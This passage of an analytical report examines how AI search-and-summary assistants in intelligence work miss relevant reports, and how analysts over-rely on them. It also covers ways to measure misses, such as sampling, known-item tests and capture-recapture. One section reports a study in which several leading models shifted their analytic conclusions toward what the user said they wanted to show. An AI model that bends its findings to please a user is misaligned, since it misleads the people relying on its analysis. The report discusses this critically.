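Each rate must count only the reports that survived the stage before. A test that hands the model the right documents and checks its summary measures r₄ and nothing else. With illustrative rates, the example of 50 relevant reports works out like this:

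| Stage | Rate | Relevant reports left, on average | Extra reports shown if this stage lost half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion and splitting | 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.8 |
| Search and first cut-off | 0.80 | 38.0 | 3.8 |
| Re-ranking and reading | 0.90 | 34.2 | 1.7 |
| Writing | 0.90 | 30.8 | 1.7 |

Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62, so the stages together keep about 31 of 50 reports and lose 19. No stage loses more than a fifth of the reports that reach it, so a team that tested only its own stage might be satisfied with the result.

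Improving the search would help most here. Halving its losses, from 20% to 10%, would show the analyst nearly four more reports, more than twice the gain from halving the losses in writing. Small improvements also help most at the weakest stage, because raising a stage's rate by one percentage point raises overall recall by the ratio of overall recall to that stage's rate, in percentage points. Cost could change which stage to improve first, since rescanning a few boxes of paper may be much cheaper than building a better search.

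The table also shows how little an agency can gain by improving only the language model that reads and writes. With the old index and search, even a perfect model could show only 38 of the 50 reports.

### Searching again

An agent that searches repeatedly can find some of the reports that a single search misses. If its later searches found half of the reports the first one missed, the search rate would rise from 0.80 to 0.90, and the analyst would see about 35 reports instead of 31.

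It is unclear how close agents come to this. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave agents tasks that required tools and steadily increased the amount of material in their environment. With about 8,000 tokens of material, most models completed more than 70% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%, but accuracy fell quickly as the material grew. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash retrieved far more of the material than open-source models did, which probably helps explain why they did better. However, LOCA-bench measures completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task without finding every relevant document. Newer models may also handle large amounts of material better.

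Repeated searching has some limits that a better model won't remove. It can't recover a report that was lost at ingestion. If none of the first results mentions furniture, the agent has no reason to search for that word. The agent can also lose a report it has already found, because a system that reaches its context limit may discard the earliest material.

### How the question steers the answer

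The wording of a question affects which reports the search returns. If the analyst asks "What shows that the brigade is staying at its base?", the search will tend to return passages about maintenance, leave rosters and routine exercises, because their vectors are close to the question's vector. The system is working as designed, but the analyst may mistake a one-sided selection for a balanced one.

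The model may then favour the answer that the analyst seems to want. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created artificial price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. They built in an average price rise of 4.17% by the end of the period, so they knew the right answer. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data under three wordings of the request. One asked the model to determine the effect of mergers, and the other two said that the user wanted to show either that hospitals raised prices or that they did not. The study included 2,160 runs, counting those on a second version of the data about shops.

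The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording tended to change their conclusions most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. An agency that chooses its assistant by accuracy tests alone might therefore pick one that readily changes its conclusions to suit the user.

The result may not fully apply to intelligence work, because a request to show that prices did not rise is close to an instruction to argue one side, and the models were analysing numbers, not choosing among reports. Still, analysts are sometimes asked to find support for a particular view. An analyst could ask the question neutrally, then once in each direction, and see whether the assistant cites different reports.

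### Why the odd report is the likeliest to go missing

An average recall of 62% can hide a much lower rate for unusual reports. Suppose that 5 of the 50 relevant reports are rare, oddly worded or in code, like the one about the furniture, and that they do worse at every stage:

- Recall for the 5 odd reports = 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 15%, or fewer than one report
- Recall for the 45 ordinary reports = 30 ÷ 45 ≈ 67%
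- Overall recall ≈ 31 ÷ 50 = 62%

These rates are invented, but there are reasons to expect the pattern. Scanning software and translators make more mistakes with unfamiliar names and slang. Searches do badly when the question and the document share few words, as the BRIGHT results show. A model that writes a short summary may also omit the single report that disagrees with thirty others, or mention it only briefly.

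*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that some documents may be unreachable because they can't be the nearest match to any question, and that outliers are most at risk. This can't happen if all vectors have the same length, as in most leading encoders, because every document is then the nearest match to a question with exactly the same vector. Even then, an analyst asking about missiles is unlikely to type a question whose vector matches that of a passage about furniture.

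Being unusual can also make a report easier to find. An analyst who knows what "the furniture" means can find the report in seconds with a keyword search, and models are very good at spotting a sentence that doesn't belong with the text around it. But the analyst may have to read the report to learn the code word, and a sentence about furniture doesn't stand out among reports on haulage.

This matters most for warning, the part of intelligence work that alerts decision-makers to a threat while they can still act. Shortly before a surprise attack, most reports may still describe routine activity, because that is what most of the enemy's forces are doing. The first signs of a change may appear in only one or two reports, perhaps from a new source, and people planning an attack have good reason to avoid plain language. In the example, the assistant could cite 30 reports that correctly place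 the brigade in its barracks on Monday and still leave out the report about Thursday night.

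## Do analysts notice what is missing, and would they miss less by reading for themselves?

Analysts would probably notice few of the reports that an assistant fails to show them. People using automated aids often miss events that the aid doesn't flag, even when they have accurate instruments to check. People searching large collections can also badly overestimate how much they have found. But analysts would miss a great deal by reading for themselves too, and in several comparisons software has found more of the relevant documents than people have. An agency could therefore miss fewer reports with an assistant but be less likely to discover the ones it does miss.

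Most of the evidence comes from students, doctors, lawyers and pilots, because studies of working analysts are few and small. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a test in which professional threat hunters took planted material to be genuine, but only ten took part. The review also reports that experienced cyber-threat analysts who hesitate to use language models worry mainly about fabrication and the difficulty of verifying answers.

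### Wrong prompts and absent prompts

Psychologists who study automation distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no prompt came. An analyst who repeats a false claim from the assistant's answer makes an error of commission. If the assistant leaves out the report about Thursday night and the analyst gives no warning, the analyst makes an error of omission. Both come from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's prompts and to do nothing without them.

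In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors with a simple flight simulator. Their 80 student volunteers had to respond when a gauge entered a danger zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer that prompted them, and half relied on the instruments alone. The researchers told the students with the computer that it could fail but that the instruments were always right.

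Of the 100 events, the computer prompted 88 correctly, gave a wrong prompt for six and gave none for another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average results:

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | About 6 |
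| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

("About 6" is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid still improved overall performance, because students working alone missed many ordinary events. It helped them catch about 11 more events, but led them to get about two wrong when it gave no prompt and about four wrong when it gave an incorrect one. The aid is therefore worth using if all the events matter equally, but not if an event it fails to announce is an engine fire.

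The students missed events that the aid failed to announce, even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced their errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no detectable effect on errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt did not help. It could hardly have reduced errors of omission, since an event with no prompt also had no reminder. Citations have the same limitation, because they accompany only the evidence that the assistant includes.

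Students did not do better in pairs either. The second student also had to solve arithmetic problems, so a colleague who only looked for missed events might have helped more.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The same pilots said afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a related study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" signs that had not been there. So if an agency asks its analysts how they check an assistant's answers, they may sincerely describe more careful checking than they actually do. The pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant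 effect.

Analysts might miss less than the students in these experiments did, because an analyst may have hours to think about an answer and the students had ten seconds to notice a gauge. But analysts might also miss more, because the students could have caught every event by looking at another part of the screen, while an analyst who can reach the evidence only through the assistant has no other way to check it.

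### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

A search can mislead people even when they know the subject well and take their time. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied a keyword search system that held almost 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defence lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches, and the lawyers read the results and asked for more. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

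Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the collection where missed documents were likely to be. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing they were not ordinary search results. Averaged over 40 requests, precision was 79% and recall was 20%. True recall was probably lower, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

The lawyers recognised relevant documents with almost perfect consistency when they saw the same ones again, so carelessness does not explain what they missed. They could not recognise documents that nobody had shown them. Four out of five documents they did see were relevant, so the search must have looked successful. Having the lawyers search for themselves also made little difference. When they repeated five of the searches, their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance.

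The searches missed documents mainly because people had used unexpected words. In one request, critics of the event called it an "accident", but those involved, who might have been to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The missing 80% of documents were therefore not a random sample, and may have included some of the most useful ones for understanding who was at fault. Another subject had at least five names, including "wire warp" and "the Roman circle method", and the researchers spent more than 40 hours following it from one name to the next.

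Search has improved greatly since then. In discussing the study, Salton (1986) listed ways to broaden a search, such as adding synonyms and related terms, and a modern assistant can do this without being asked. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant would find today. The gap of 55 percentage points between what the lawyers thought they had found and what they had actually found is more relevant, because better software doesn't remove its cause. The lawyers judged the search by the documents it returned, and an analyst reading an assistant's answer has to do the same.

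### Looking for gaps with the source in hand

People do somewhat better when they have the source and know to look for omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked clinicians to review AI summaries beside the original medical documents and mark what the summaries had left out. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. When software highlighted passages that seemed important and missing, the clinicians found 60.3% themselves, and their findings and the highlights together covered 79.0%. Reviewing took no longer with the highlights. The study was preliminary, with 75 reviews by three clinicians, all co-authors, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

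Even so, people who were looking for omissions and had the complete source beside them missed about half. Analysts would probably miss more in ordinary work, because they read an answer to use it rather than to check it for omissions.

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, was closer to ordinary work. As PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes it, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. They missed most errors of both kinds, even though they could read the patient's message and had years of training in what a good reply should include.

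Doctors who check a note of their own consultation have another advantage, because they were in the room. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a doctor can find an omission only by realising that something is absent and reconstructing the conversation from memory. That is hard, but the analyst, who did not hear the drivers talk about furniture, has no memory of the conversation to work from.

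Checking habits also vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using AI to write their notes. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes and 16% a tenth or fewer. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot in which 94.7% of the AI's notes had no serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% without any edits. Some of those doctors may have read the note carefully and found nothing to change, but a tool that is nearly always right gives its users little practice at catching errors.

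### What reliance on language models looks like

Research on language models has concentrated on errors of commission. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that researchers commonly define overreliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating a task one shouldn't. In a typical experiment, researchers plant a false statement and count how many people accept it. This measures how carefully people check what they are shown, and they probably check no more carefully for what has been left out.

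People often check AI suggestions badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a much higher error rate than most hospitals would tolerate. The review found no direct test of whether a language model's fluency makes such reliance worse.

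Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the screen activity of 77 people from two universities as they worked with a chatbot that gave some false answers. Those who accepted more of the false information tended to copy whole passages and to skip the task instructions at the start. Some hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the false answer anyway. An analyst who suspects a gap and asks the assistant whether anything is missing could easily accept a false answer in the same way.

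Visible searching may add to the problem. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people trust a chatbot's answers more when it searches the web, but in the paper's own tests of three leading models, web search did not consistently improve the answers. An intelligence assistant always searches and cites, so analysts may give it this extra trust whether or not its search was thorough.

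Few members of the public open the sources that AI answers cite. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. Analysts surely open more sources, since they have to defend their assessments to reviewers. Reading a cited report in full gives them some chance of noticing an omission, because it may refer to another report that the answer doesn't mention. But they can follow that lead only if they have a way to retrieve the other report.

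People can also miss evidence when they ask narrow questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people tend to choose search terms that reflect what they already believe. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful may search for its risks, find pages about risks and end up more convinced. People changed their beliefs more when they received broader results. The effect appeared with AI chatbots as well as ordinary search engines.

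Blair and Maron show how severe the effect can be in a keyword search. Suppose that a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each useful word, that each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document, and that these chances are independent. If the search returns only documents with all five words that it needs, then:

Recall = (0.7 × 0.7)⁵ ≈ 2.8%

Searchers add words because a broad search returns thousands of documents and each extra word shortens the list, but each word can also exclude relevant documents that don't contain it. An assistant that searches by meaning avoids this problem because it doesn't need every word to match. However, it can leave the searcher unaware of how much is unread, because it answers a broad question in four paragraphs where a keyword search might return 4,000 documents.

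Reliance may be weaker outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, so there was no sign that doctors simply adopted its assessments. This is encouraging, but the doctors could also question and examine the patients themselves. The trial suggests that people can use an AI system sensibly when they have good evidence of their own, but it does not show how they would behave without that evidence.

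### Losing the ability to look

Working with AI may also make people worse at finding things without it. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

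The task resembles an analyst's because the doctor scans a lot of normal material for something that may not be there. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive when the AI was off. Either would matter to an agency that expects its analysts to take over when the assistant fails.

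Some loss of skill is harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of calculators, which have made people slower at mental arithmetic but are so reliable that this hardly matters. The same argument would apply to searching if an agency knew that its assistant found nearly everything.

Analysts also learn what is normal by reading raw traffic, so they can tell when something expected has not arrived. Someone who has only read summaries of the missile brigade's activity may not know that it requests fuel every Tuesday, and so won't ask why there is no request this week. No experiment seems to have measured how much of this knowledge analysts lose when they stop reading the traffic, but they probably wouldn't acquire it from answers to specific questions.

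### Nobody reads most of it now

Even if all this is true, an assistant could still be an improvement, because intelligence services already collect more than their staff can examine. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, notes that analysts spend much of their time on routine updates and on summarising fragmented reports. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit says that the ability to summarise quickly may make language models essential for analysts who draw on every kind of source.

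*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) makes a similar point about policing, where officers may hold more video than they could search in a reasonable time without automation. An omission by a tool that does something new might then have little effect, because the police are no worse off if software misses a face in a recording that nobody was going to watch.

This is a strong argument. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each day and an office can read 200. If the staff chose at random, they would see 20% of the relevant ones. They do better by using titles and keywords, and might reach 50%. An assistant that searches all 1,000 and shows them 62% of the relevant reports gives them more. The comparison may favour the assistant even more when an analyst has an hour to answer a question.

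The best experiment in an intelligence setting supports this view. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers on an intelligence master's course 50 news articles about a poison gas attack in Syria, about a third of which were directly useful. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about the attack, citing a source for each answer, and to judge how likely various claims were. Fourteen could use AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, and the other fifteen had a keyword search.

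The AI group averaged 18.2 on the factual part of the task, compared with 11.5 for the keyword group. The AI group's judgements of likelihood were also closer to those of seven military intelligence experts. The AI group was no more confident than the keyword group, so there was no sign that the AI had made its members complacent. These results are some of the best evidence against assuming that analysts would behave like the students in the flight simulator.

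The AI group's advantage came mostly from questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. The group did not do significantly better on questions that required longer arguments from ambiguous material, and whether a brigade is about to move is usually that kind of question. The experiment also did not count the relevant articles each group missed, and searching 50 articles is far easier than searching 100,000 reports. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, an AI company. Still, an agency that rejected assistants because they miss things would have to explain why it preferred the keyword group's result.

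### Human and machine recall

Legal review provides a larger comparison. Lawyers in a big case must hand over the relevant documents from collections that may run to millions, and for decades they assumed that the best method was for people to read everything. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two new teams review a sample of documents from a completed case. Each team identified only about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked as relevant, and two software systems did about as well as the teams. These figures don't purely measure missed documents, because people disagree so much about relevance, but they show that human reading is a much less reliable standard than it seems.

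Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery*, compared the two methods on five legal requests. Manual reviewers found 59% of the relevant documents on average, with 32% precision. Teams that combined software with human judgement found 77%, with 85% precision, and their people read only about 2% of the collection.

Medical researchers face a similar task when they prepare a systematic review, which is meant to find every study on a question. They search databases and then screen thousands of abstracts. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) found that screening by a single reviewer missed 13% of relevant studies, while screening by two reviewers missed about 3%. A second reader therefore helped far more here than in Skitka's simulator. The two reviewers made separate decisions on the same complete material, while the students in the simulator shared a screen and an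 aid.

Language models now do this work very well. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built a system that found 96.7% of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. Both were about equally good at rejecting irrelevant studies. When the researchers used the system to repeat 12 published reviews, it also found eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. Newer models are unlikely to do worse.

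However, we shouldn't expect 96.7% from an intelligence assistant. In screening, the model judges every record on the list, one at a time, whereas an assistant usually reads only what its search returns. The legal teams also spent time correcting their software and looking for what it had missed, which an analyst who asks one question and gets one answer doesn't do.

For an important question, an agency could copy the screening method by having a model read the whole collection. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, reading the 50 million tokens in the example collection would cost $50, while a person would need about 83 working weeks to read them. Reading everything would avoid the losses at the search stage, which were the largest in the earlier example, though the model might still reject the page about furniture as irrelevant. Given these comparisons, agencies have good reason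 to use more machine reading, and some reason to doubt that getting a quick answer from an assistant is the best way to do it.

Recall tests leave out one advantage of human reading because they begin with a question and count the documents that answer it. An analyst who reads the morning's traffic may come across something nobody had asked about, which an assistant that waits for a question won't show.

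### How higher recall can leave more unseen

The share of relevant reports that nobody ever sees depends on how many the first search misses and how many of those come to light later:

Share never seen = (1 − recall) × (1 − share of misses that surface later)

Missed reports can surface when a colleague mentions one, when a later report refers back to it or when the analyst finds it while looking for something else. All of these become less likely once everyone uses the same assistant, because colleagues will tend to have the same gaps. With invented but plausible rates, an office could have three arrangements:

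- Reading and keyword search, with 50% recall and 40% of misses surfacing later: 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% never seen
- An assistant as the only route, with 62% recall and 5% of misses surfacing later: 0.38 × 0.95 ≈ 36% never seen
- The same assistant alongside the older methods, with 62% recall and 40% of misses surfacing later: 0.38 × 0.60 ≈ 23% never seen

The assistant shows each analyst more reports than the old methods did, but when it is the only route, more reports are never seen. It would need a recall of about 68% to match the old methods on unseen reports, and at 80% it would be clearly better, with 19% never seen. A good enough assistant can therefore be worth using even as the only route, if all reports matter equally and the agency knows the assistant's recall.

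Neither condition is safe to assume. If the assistant finds only 15% of oddly worded reports, as in the earlier example, and 5% of its misses surface later, about 81% of those reports stay unseen. People would also struggle to find them, but even if reading and keyword search found only 30% at first, and 40% of the misses surfaced later, 42% would stay unseen. An agency could therefore raise its average recall but become worse at giving warning because it misses more of the oddly worded reports.

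The third arrangement does better than the other two, but it assumes that analysts keep reading and searching often enough to find missed reports, which takes time the assistant was supposed to save. The volume of unread material justifies giving analysts an assistant but not taking away their other routes to the evidence.

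## What does it prove when the assistant finds nothing, and how can misses be measured?

When an assistant finds no sign of a threat, the result is somewhat reassuring, and more so the likelier the analyst was to see a sign if the threat were real. An agency can estimate how the assistant affects that likelihood by measuring how many relevant reports the assistant misses, but the methods for measuring misses are weakest for rare warnings.

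### How far silence should lower belief

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the missile brigade is about to leave its base, and asks the assistant for any sign of it. Let d be the chance that a real threat produces a warning the analyst sees, and suppose that a false alarm appears 5% of the time when there is no threat. If the assistant shows no warning, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

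Chance of a threat after silence = 0.10 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.90 × 0.95]

The numerator is the chance that there is a threat and the analyst sees no warning of it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no threat and no false alarm.

- If d is 0.60, silence leaves 0.040 ÷ 0.895 ≈ 4.5%.
- If d is 0.95, silence leaves 0.005 ÷ 0.860 ≈ 0.6%.

An analyst who believes that d is 0.95 when it is really 0.60 will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly eight. This could easily change a decision. If going on alert costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%. The correct risk is 4.5%, so the government should go on alert, but the analyst's estimate of 0.6% would lead it to stand down.

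The assistant's recall is only one part of d. The threat must also leave traces, the agency must collect them, and the analyst must recognise the report as a warning. Suppose the agency collects a warning in 80% of real cases and the analyst always recognises one. Then d is 0.80 multiplied by the chance that the assistant shows the warning:

| Chance that the assistant shows a collected warning | d | Chance of a threat after silence |
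|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 0.60 | 4.5% |
| 15%, as for the oddly worded reports in the earlier example | 0.12 | 9.3% |
| Channel switched off | 0 | 10% |

Even a perfect assistant would not justify the figure of 0.6%, because it can't show a warning that nobody collected. The analyst learns almost nothing from silence if the only warning is an oddly worded report, and nothing at all if the channel is off, because the channel would be silent with or without a threat. (False alarms are also impossible then, so the 0.95 in the formula becomes 1.) Israeli leaders made roughly this mistake before the 1973 war, when they relied on listening devices that were switched off.

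Analysts often can't be sure that a channel is working. Suppose d is 0.95 when it works, but there is a 10% chance it has failed unnoticed. The chance of a threat after silence is then 1.7%, nearly three times the figure for a channel that certainly works. Asking the assistant for something it should find, such as last Tuesday's fuel request, would show that the channel is on, but not that the assistant can find a warning in code.

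### Asking a second time

An analyst who sees no warning may ask again. If the second query has the same d of 0.60 and the same false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's, a second answer with no warning lowers the chance of a threat from 4.5% to 1.9%. If the second query shares every miss and every false alarm with the first, the chance stays at 4.5%. This is common-cause failure again, and the danger is that the analyst will treat two answers with no warning as twice the evidence.

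Asking the same assistant a reworded question probably falls between these extremes. If the second query has a 70% chance of missing a threat that the first one missed, rather than 40%, the figure falls only to 3.3%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give an exact formula for what extra searches add:

Share missed by all searches = (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × (1 − γ₃) × …

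Here γ₁ is the recall of the first search. Each later γ is the chance that a search finds a relevant item that every earlier search missed. Suppose an assistant with 62% recall gets a second tool that also has 62% recall:

- If the tools fail independently, γ₂ is 0.62 and together they miss 0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 14% of relevant reports.
- If the second tool finds only a tenth of what the first missed, they miss 0.38 × 0.90 ≈ 34%.

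A weaker tool can be the better choice if it fails independently. With only 40% recall, it would cut the share missed from 38% to about 23% (0.38 × 0.60).

### Sampling the reports that nobody saw

An agency can't learn how much an assistant misses by checking what it shows. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two collections in which the assistant shows the same reports. The other reports are all irrelevant in one collection and all relevant in the other, but someone who checks only the reports shown would see no difference. To put any limit on the misses, the agency has to examine some reports that the assistant did not show.

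The most direct way to measure misses is to have people read a random sample of the reports the assistant didn't show. In the running example, the assistant shows 31 of 100,000 reports, leaving 99,969, including the 19 relevant ones it missed. Suppose staff read 1,500 of these, which takes 50 hours at two minutes each, and find nothing relevant. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a random sample of n items contains no relevant ones, we can be 95% confident that the true share of relevant items is at most about 3 ÷ n.

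- Highest plausible share of relevant reports = 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%
- Highest plausible number of misses = 0.2% × 99,969 ≈ 200
- Lowest plausible recall = 31 ÷ (31 + 200) ≈ 13%

An analyst could therefore read for more than a week without finding a miss, even if the assistant had found only 13% of the relevant reports. If the pile contained 19 misses, a sample of this size would include none of them about 75% of the time.

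To rule out as many as 19 misses, staff would have to read roughly 15,000 reports and find none relevant. That would take about 500 hours. A cleverer procedure wouldn't help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the average number of unshown reports an audit must read grows in proportion to the size of the unshown pile divided by the number of misses it needs to rule out. This holds even if the auditors choose each report based on what they have already found.

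The proof applies to audits that assume nothing about where the misses are. An agency could read less by sampling only where it expects misses, as Blair and Maron did in their study of lawyers. That is a good way to find misses, but it can't show that there are few elsewhere.

A language model could also do the reading, which would cost about $7.50 for 15,000 reports at the earlier price of $1 per million tokens. But the rule of three assumes that the reader recognises every relevant report. If the model recognises only 80% of them, the limit for the smaller sample rises from 200 misses to 250. A bigger sample won't help if the model takes the page about furniture literally.

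Lawyers call the share of unshown documents that are relevant "elusion", and it is easy to misread. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-review guide by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. If software sets aside 900,000 documents and 5% of those are relevant, it has missed 45,000 and its recall is only 55%. Elusion understates misses far more when relevant documents are rare. In the running example, elusion is only 0.019%, but the assistant has missed 38% of the relevant documents.

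Sampling works much better when misses are common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, collected papers by keyword search. It then sampled from a pool of 132,899 papers that the search had not captured and estimated that about 4,761 of them were relevant. This meant the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 62.5%. The estimate could be that precise because about one paper in 28 in the pool was relevant. In the running example, the rate is about one report in 5,300.

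It takes less work to sample only the reports that the search returned but the assistant left out of its answer. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a similar check on a literature review. A second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found that seven should have been included. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 4.5% of exclusions were wrong, with an interval of 0.7% to 8.4%. They point out that this estimate does not account for papers their searches never returned. For the assistant, such a check would cover only about seven of the 19 misses, because the search never returns the other 12.

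An agency has to settle on one version of the assistant before it samples reports to test it. If engineers study the misses and repair the search, they need a fresh sample to test the repair, because the new version may only be better at finding the reports in the old sample.

### Testing with reports already known to matter

A known-item test avoids the problem of rarity by starting with reports known to be relevant. Staff gather relevant reports they found without the assistant, ask it questions that those reports help to answer, and count how many of them it shows. If it shows 13 of 20, estimated recall is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 82%.

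That is imprecise, but it may be enough to correct an overconfident analyst. If the agency collects a warning in 80% of real cases, a recall between 43% and 82% puts d between about 0.35 and 0.65. The chance of a threat when the assistant finds nothing would then be 4% to 7%. So 20 reports are enough to reject the figure of 0.6%, if they resemble the warning the analyst is looking for.

Showing that an assistant is good takes more reports. It would have to find every one of 59 known reports before the agency could be 95% confident that its recall was at least 95%.

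Medical researchers have long used this method to test literature searches. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three search filters, which are ready-made sets of search terms, on 1,456 clinical trials that earlier reviews had included and that were known to be in the MEDLINE database. The filters found 98%, 94% and 91% of the trials. The best filter missed 34 trials across 105 reviews, but ten of the missed trials belonged to a single review. An intelligence analyst's assistant could likewise do well on average and badly on one country or weapon.

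Misses can also depend on wording. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) tested a carefully developed search over two databases and found that it missed about one known relevant record in seven. The misses were concentrated among papers that didn't use the field's usual vocabulary, including some foundational ones. A search could miss the furniture report for the same reason.

The main weakness of known-item tests is that somebody had to find the items first. If the items come from the assistant's own earlier answers, the assistant will do well. Better sources are reports that analysts found in the daily traffic and reports whose importance became clear only after an event. Even these leave out any report that nobody has noticed, so the test tends to overestimate recall.

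An agency can make the test harder by altering the known reports. It might replace "launcher" with an invented code word, add scanning errors or rewrite a passage in slang, then check whether the assistant still finds the reports. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe such stress tests and calculate what the results can guarantee. For example, if testers draw one altered version of each of 300 relevant items and the search finds them all, they can be 97.5% confident that it misses no more than about 1.2% of such versions. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of alteration the testers chose, and a real adversary might use others.

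### Comparing two searches

The third method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. If half of a later catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the water. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to an 1896 estimate of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and applies it to literature searches.

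Suppose the assistant finds 31 relevant reports, an analyst's separate search finds 20, and 12 reports appear in both. The assistant found 12 of the analyst's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of everything relevant, then:

Estimated total = 31 × 20 ÷ 12 ≈ 52

This estimate is close to the true total of 50. The two searches together found 39 different reports, so the estimate implies that about 13 remain unseen. The agency gets this figure without reading thousands of irrelevant reports.

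The estimate depends on the two searches being independent and on every relevant report being equally easy to find. If both find the same easy reports, 18 might overlap instead of 12:

Estimated total = 31 × 20 ÷ 18 ≈ 34

The searches have now found 33 different reports, so the agency would conclude that it has missed only one or two, when it has actually missed 17.

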